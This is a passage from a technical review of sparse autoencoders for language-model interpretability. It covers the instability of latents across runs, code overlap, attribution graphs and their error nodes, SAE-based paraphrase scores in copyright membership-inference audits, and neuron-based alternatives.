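| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU autoencoders more reproducible than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active latents, which pulled down its average. The table also shows that ReLU's stability comes with clearly worse reconstruction at about the same number of active latents. More training reduced TopK's unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

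Unstable latents matter less to GPT-2's predictions than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents are active less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still increased reconstruction error and next-token loss much more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

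An unstable latent may still describe something real. If the model stores a property in a plane, as with the circle of weekdays, several sets of directions can span that plane equally well, and each run may learn a different set. To test this, the researchers took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run and found that they accounted for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as for those of the original. The unstable latents of the two runs therefore spanned largely the same subspace, even though the individual vectors differed.

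That region is fairly large, with an effective number of dimensions equal to 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with 80% to 81% for stable latents. Some of the gap may be due to the number of vectors, since there were about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,600 stable ones.

An artificial example shows that the mechanism is possible. Among 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. The latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while those for the other 80 reappeared almost every time. Different choices of direction within the plane can't fully explain this, because four evenly spaced vectors come within 45 degrees of every direction in a plane, which is close enough to count as a match. The autoencoders must have used fewer or unevenly spaced vectors there, or vectors that pointed partly out of the plane.

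### Pooling several runs

The 96 runs also suggest a way to reduce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the dictionary vectors from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. The method needed only a modest number of runs. Dictionaries built from the vectors with the lowest rates reconstructed much worse.

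Pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, and its stability comes from selection. The further training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that a few of the unstable directions help reconstruction. The researchers say they haven't shown that a single training run could be as stable without a tradeoff.

### From different dictionaries to different codes

Someone reading an explanation sees the active latents for one vector, so the agreement between codes matters more than the agreement between whole dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues measured both for Pythia-160M, using autoencoders with 4,096 latents and 40 active. They matched the dictionaries, encoded the same vectors with both autoencoders, and computed the Jaccard overlap of the active sets:

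| Autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed TopK with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The TopK dictionaries match each other about as closely as those of Song and colleagues. But an overlap of 0.398 means that two codes with 40 active latents each share only about 23, so retraining the autoencoder changes the other 17 or so entries in the explanation.

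Most of the changed latents are probably weak. The distance between the matched codes was 49% of their average length, so the squared distance was about 24% of the squared length. Even if the shared latents had identical weights, the changed latents would account for only about 12% of each code's squared length, although they make up 43% of its entries. A summary based on the few strongest latents should therefore be more reproducible than the full list.

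A small difference between dictionaries can change the code greatly. A cosine similarity of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, while Mehta and Gray's guarantees cover only tiny dictionary changes. A stronger search method doesn't solve this, since the overlap fell to 0.350 when Nelson and colleagues replaced both TopK encoders with the same greedy search.

Their identifiable autoencoder, or iSAE, makes two changes to TopK. The first is to keep the scores with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so that one latent can represent a quantity and its opposite. The second is a penalty on overlap among dictionary vectors that are likely to be active together. For a set $S$ of such vectors, it is

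$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the squared singular values of the vectors in $S$. The penalty is zero if they are all perpendicular, and for two vectors with overlap $c$ it equals $c^2$.

On Pythia, all of the improvement in the codes came from the signed scores, and adding the penalty lowered the overlap between the codes from 0.631 to 0.526. When the greedy search computed the codes, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. On the vision model DINOv2, it also raised the overlap for the autoencoder's own codes, from 0.524 to 0.585. These results give some support to the theory that less overlap among active vectors makes codes more reproducible, but a simple encoder doesn't always benefit.

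ConSDL, the method from *Beyond SAEs* that solves for each code separately, outperformed six types of autoencoder across 36 settings on two vision models and two small language models. The average similarity of its dictionary vectors was 0.84, and the average correlation between the weights of matched latents was 0.78. The averages for the autoencoders work out to about 0.71 and 0.57. Its gains over the best autoencoder on each measure were much smaller, at 1.9% and 13.3%.

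The same experiments show that a dictionary can score well on similarity even when many of its latents are duplicates. On the vision model CLIP, removing ConSDL's penalty on similar active vectors raised dictionary similarity from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates, compared with one for the full method.

### When two latents count as the same

All these figures depend on what counts as a match. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three criteria for matching two latents: similar dictionary vectors, activity on the same inputs, and the same effect on the model's output when removed. They prove that the first two can disagree completely, even if both autoencoders reconstruct every vector exactly. For example, two latents could have the same dictionary vector while one is active only in contracts and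 the other only in court rulings.

One-to-one matching also handles splitting badly. If one run has a single latent for legal text and another has two narrower ones, at least one of the narrower latents can't be matched to it. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a latent correspond to several others in different proportions. They give each latent a share of its dictionary's total energy, based on its average squared weight. They then look for the way to move one dictionary's energy onto the other that minimizes the total distance moved, treating latents that are active together as close. An extra term spreads the energy slightly.

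In a tiny language model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both respond mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The calculation moves 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The two latents overlap but are not the same, since the second covers nearly everything the first does and a good deal more.

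Most of the disagreement between runs again involved weak latents. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model, the strongest latents, with half of the total energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of this disagreement. The weakest, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. These experiments compare only when latents are active, so they don't show whether matched latents have the same effect on the model.

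### Wrong answers or several right ones

In the worked example, one input had two exact codes, $0.539\,d_1 + 0.515\,d_2$ and $0.951\,d_1 + 0.309\,d_3$. Suppose one run learned $d_1$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and another learned $d_1$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. Both runs could then encode the input exactly, but with different codes. Because $d_2$ and $d_3$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, they would count as orphans.

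The two dictionaries describe the vector equally well, but as explanations they lead to different predictions about what the model does next. Removing the second latent sets the second coordinate to zero in both runs, but in the first run it also subtracts 0.412 from the first coordinate. If later layers use the two coordinates for separate purposes, $d_3$ isolates one coordinate, while $d_2$ mixes the two. If later layers use the whole plane at once, the choice of dictionary is only a matter of convenience, and an explanation should refer to the plane.

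Some disagreements are omissions. The latent for country names in court citations could describe a real pattern that the other dictionary had too few latents to include, which would make that dictionary incomplete but not contradictory. Other disagreements are probably errors. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues with 800 true features and only 80 latents, the dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.75 to the truth and 0.60 to each other. With 160 latents for 80 features, the figures were 0.95 and 0.77, a gap they attribute to several latents matching one feature equally well. But the 0.95 covers only the 80 best matches, while the 0.77 covers all 160 latents, so some of the surplus latents may match nothing.

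When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, but labels could still score highly. A latent that reappears in every run is therefore better supported than one that only has a convincing label. It can still be wrong, because all the runs minimise the same objective. If merging two features lowers that objective, as Dorrell's analysis shows it can for nested features, every run may learn the same merged latent.

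## Circuit graphs and text audits built on sparse codes

Even a latent that reappears in every training run is only one entry in a code, and the explanations people use combine many entries. Circuit graphs trace how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers, while text audits compare the codes of two passages. Reconstruction error causes the most problems in circuit graphs, and instability matters more in text audits.

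### Circuits made of latents

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that is enough to produce one behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or latents, each at a particular token, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). One behaviour they studied was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is".

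Arora and colleagues use the same sentences and measure a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and $M$ is the full model. To compute $m(C)$, the researchers hold every node outside the circuit at its average value. For $m(\varnothing)$, they hold all nodes at their averages. If $m$ is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with every node held and 3.7 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2/3.5, or 91%. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model without the circuit and should be close to 0.

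Latents leave out part of each activation, so Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as another node. They include it in the circuit if its estimated effect on the behaviour is large enough. This accounts for the missing part, but the node has no label. It also counts as one node despite being a vector with thousands of coordinates, so a circuit can look small while much of its effect goes through unexplained nodes.

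The alternative is to drop the errors and run the model on reconstructions alone. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) points out that this means inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may damage the model more than inserting one. Poduval and colleagues found large increases in loss on Gemma-2-9B, which supports this.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds graphs from a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder is a sparse coder that predicts the output of an MLP block rather than reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP output with these predictions gives a "replacement model" made of latents and the original attention layers.

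Without error correction, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, gave the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of tests. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

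To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then matches the original's activations and output exactly. The only nonlinear step left is each latent's threshold, so a latent's score before thresholding is a plain sum:

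$$h_t = \sum_{\text{latents } s} a_s w_{s\to t} \;+\; \sum_{\text{tokens } i} w_{i\to t} \;+\; \sum_{\text{errors } e} w_{e\to t}.$$

Each term is one edge into latent $t$. An edge from another latent is that latent's weight $a_s$ times a fixed connection strength. In one example, the model completes the acronym of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group with "DAG". The graph runs from latents for each word, through latents for saying its first letter, to a "say DAG" latent and the output.

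Even with an exact match, the graph can leave part of the score unexplained, because error nodes have no incoming edges and the trace stops at them. Suppose the "say DAG" latent gets 7 points of its score from other latents, 1 from the tokens and 2 from error nodes. A fifth of the score is then unexplained, and the latents that supply the 7 points also have error nodes among their inputs. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the score at every step, a three-step trace would connect only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the score to the prompt. The actual share varies from prompt to prompt.

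Simplifying the graph leaves out more. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers group by hand. For example, they group three latents that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

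Grouping latents offers some protection against instability, because the simplified diagram stays the same if rewording the prompt swaps one "digital" latent for another. But someone has to recognise that the two latents play the same role, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that grouped latents well enough.

The graph also describes the model only near the original prompt. Changing one latent can push others across their thresholds, which changes the set of active latents, and the sums above then no longer hold. Li's experiments showed that this happens often in TopK autoencoders.

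Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing latents in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, so only the last digit changed and the size stayed about right, as expected from the graph. Across prompts, the results generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

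These checks test the labeled parts of the graph. If changing a latent has the predicted effect, that part of the explanation is well supported, but an important cause may still be in an error node that nobody changed.

### A paraphrase score in copyright audits

Comparing two texts depends more on stable codes. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines a legal dispute in which a rights holder claims that a developer trained a model on a copyrighted text. The judge can't see the training data, and the developer may have paraphrased the text before training. The proposed evidence is a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data.

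A language model writes up to three paraphrases of each document, and the researchers use sparse codes to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. The semantic persistence score is the cosine similarity between the code of a passage and the code of its paraphrase, averaged over the passages in a document. The researchers aim for a high score and little overlap in wording. The codes come from a public SAE for Gemma 2B, which is not the model being audited.

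Paraphrasing weakened the membership tests. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They measured the tests by AUC, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUC was 0.66 to 0.69 after training on the original texts and 0.56 to 0.60 after training on paraphrases. For the strongest test, it fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of texts outside the training data, that test found 12% to 20% of the training texts without paraphrasing and 3% to 8% with it. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the tests still reached an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8.

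They also made a second set of paraphrases with names, numbers and dates replaced by placeholders. These are the average persistence scores:

| Texts | Facts kept | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.721 | 0.657 |
| PubMed papers | 0.729 | 0.610 |
| Wikipedia | 0.687 | 0.495 |
| General web text | 0.634 | 0.541 |
| Hacker News | 0.574 | 0.518 |

Removing the facts lowered the score for every collection, with SAEs for three language models. This supports using the score to compare two versions of one document. But part of the drop may come from the placeholders, since a string such as "FACT_1" changes the activations even if the sentence loses nothing important.

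No single threshold separates the two columns. The researchers use 0.60 as a signal to stop generating paraphrases and warn against treating it as a general standard. At 0.60, the average Hacker News paraphrase with facts kept would fail, and the average arXiv paraphrase with facts removed would pass. The choice of SAE affects the score about as much as removing the facts does. Paraphrases with facts removed averaged 0.641 at layer 17 of Gemma 2B, slightly above the 0.626 to 0.628 that paraphrases with facts kept scored on Pythia-70M.

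Swaps among weak latents barely affect this score because it accounts for weights. If latents with a share $p$ of a code's squared length are replaced by others with the same total squared length, and the rest stays the same, the cosine similarity is $1-p$. Nelson and colleagues' two codes for the same vector shared only about 23 of 40 latents after matching, but their cosine similarity would be about 0.88. Swaps among strong latents lower the score much more. In the worked example, two inputs with a similarity of 0.9998 had one-entry codes with a similarity of 0.

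A low score therefore doesn't show whether the meaning changed or the code did. That affects the argument about evidence, because Ertan and colleagues count two texts as equivalent only if their score reaches a threshold, then ask whether a membership test gives nearly the same result on both. If an unstable code gives a faithful paraphrase a low score, that paraphrase drops out of the comparison and the test can look more robust than it is. If reconstruction error makes the code miss a changed fact, two different texts count as equivalent and the test can look less robust than it is.

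If a court used such a score as direct evidence of copying, the developer could also search for rewordings that keep the meaning but change the code, and each side could choose the SAE that suited its case.

Some of the evidence that membership tests are weak doesn't depend on the codes. Ertan and colleagues also had language models grade the fine-tuned models' answers to questions about the training texts. The average grade was 52.8 out of 100 after training on paraphrases and 49.5 after training on the originals, so the paraphrases apparently taught the content just as well. But the model already scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning, so a loss of content would be hard to detect.

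### Reconstruction quality and the effects of latents

Two tests from 2026 examine whether a good reconstruction is enough for an explanation that predicts behaviour. One, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, found that the effects of removing individual latents mostly add up. They don't add up when, for example, either of two latents can supply the same fact. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both removes the fact, so adding the individual effects wrongly predicts no change.

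To allow for such cases, the researchers added a term for each pair among the 16 strongest latents. This raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996 across 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The correlation improved in all 18, though the simple sum was already very good.

Steering effects were much less additive. The researchers added 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B in different combinations and measured the effect on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The sum of the individual effects left about 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced that to 39%. Testing latents separately is therefore not a reliable way to predict how they will affect a model in combination.

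Reconstruction quality didn't predict which autoencoders had latents that combine predictably. Across six autoencoders for Gemma-3 1B, the researchers used the additive prediction to choose the best combination of latents. The chosen combination's shortfall from the true best had a correlation of only 0.005 to 0.028 with the fraction of variance unexplained. The experiments on removing latents left the reconstruction error in the activation, so they measure how well the labelled latents combine but not how much of the behaviour depends on the unlabelled error.

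The second test reuses an SAE after someone has compressed the language model. Gupte and colleagues set half of the language model's weights to zero and left the SAE unchanged. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda and SparseGPT, two other methods, also consider the activations that each weight multiplies. These are the averages for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B:

| Pruning method | KL score | Variance explained | Removing a spurious link | Selective removal |
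|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.778 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.828 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

The last two columns measure the effects of switching off latents. One shows whether switching off ten latents breaks an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession. The other shows whether switching off the latents for one category affects only that category.

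After magnitude pruning, the KL score still looks good, while the intervention scores fall by 57% and 79%. Part of this contrast arises because the KL score has the same weakness as loss recovered. The share not recovered more than triples, from 1.1% to 3.6%, and explained variance also drops clearly.

Wanda provides the stronger evidence that an SAE can keep reconstructing well while its latents become less useful for changing behaviour. The KL score didn't fall and explained variance fell only slightly, but the intervention scores were 21% and 28% lower.

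The cause may be in the language model as well as the SAE. Gemma had a perplexity of 212 after Wanda pruned half its weights evenly across layers, and 141 after SparseGPT did the same. A perplexity of 212 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 212 equally likely tokens. A model that damaged may no longer represent gender or profession clearly, in which case no set of latents would work well. Retraining the SAE on the pruned model would help separate the two causes, but Gupte and colleagues leave that to future work.

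### Discovering a concept or acting on one

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can still be useful because the disappointing results mostly concern concepts the researcher already knows. In one comparison across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE codes did no better than classifiers trained on the dense vectors. In another, with 500 concepts, simple methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting or fine-tuning steered the model better. Reconstruction error makes the first result unsurprising, since a code can't contain more information about a concept than the vector it came from.

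Discovery is different because the researcher can't name the concept in advance. For example, a researcher studying what makes people click on news headlines can search an SAE's thousands of latents for ones that predict clicks. The researcher can then test a labelled concept without the sparse code, by having people or a language model mark which new headlines contain it and checking whether those headlines get more clicks.

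Both failures are easier to tolerate here. Reconstruction error may hide a good hypothesis, and another training run may suggest different ones, but neither changes whether a hypothesis holds up when someone tests it on new data. Interventions on attribution graphs similarly test hypotheses about a model's internal steps.

However, an auditor who finds no latent for a concept such as deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The concept could be in the reconstruction error, or it could be one of the rare features that a particular training run missed.

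### Neurons as the units

Researchers can also avoid the reconstruction error by using the model's own neurons. The output of an MLP layer is exactly

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. No error node is needed for this layer, and there is no second dictionary to disagree with the first. In current language models, the activations also change continuously with the input.

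Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than latents partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP output instead of the activations $h_i$. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then switched to estimating each neuron's effect with a linear approximation of the model for each input. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences not used to select them. This circuit was as sparse as SAE circuits for the same layers.

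Neurons can also be easier to interpret by what they add to the residual stream than by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that has the same output for inputs with little in common, promoting the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

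A complete list of neurons is far too long to be an explanation, though. Keeping only the strongest ones again leaves part out, and neurons near the cutoff can swap places. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that even making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

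Neurons have a limitation similar to that of SAEs when used to detect known concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

Neurons also explain only the MLP layers. They don't break down attention patterns, and they don't divide the residual stream into readable parts, because it also contains token embeddings and attention outputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream even if MLP neurons have none. If that is right, reading a single residual-stream vector will still require some kind of dictionary.
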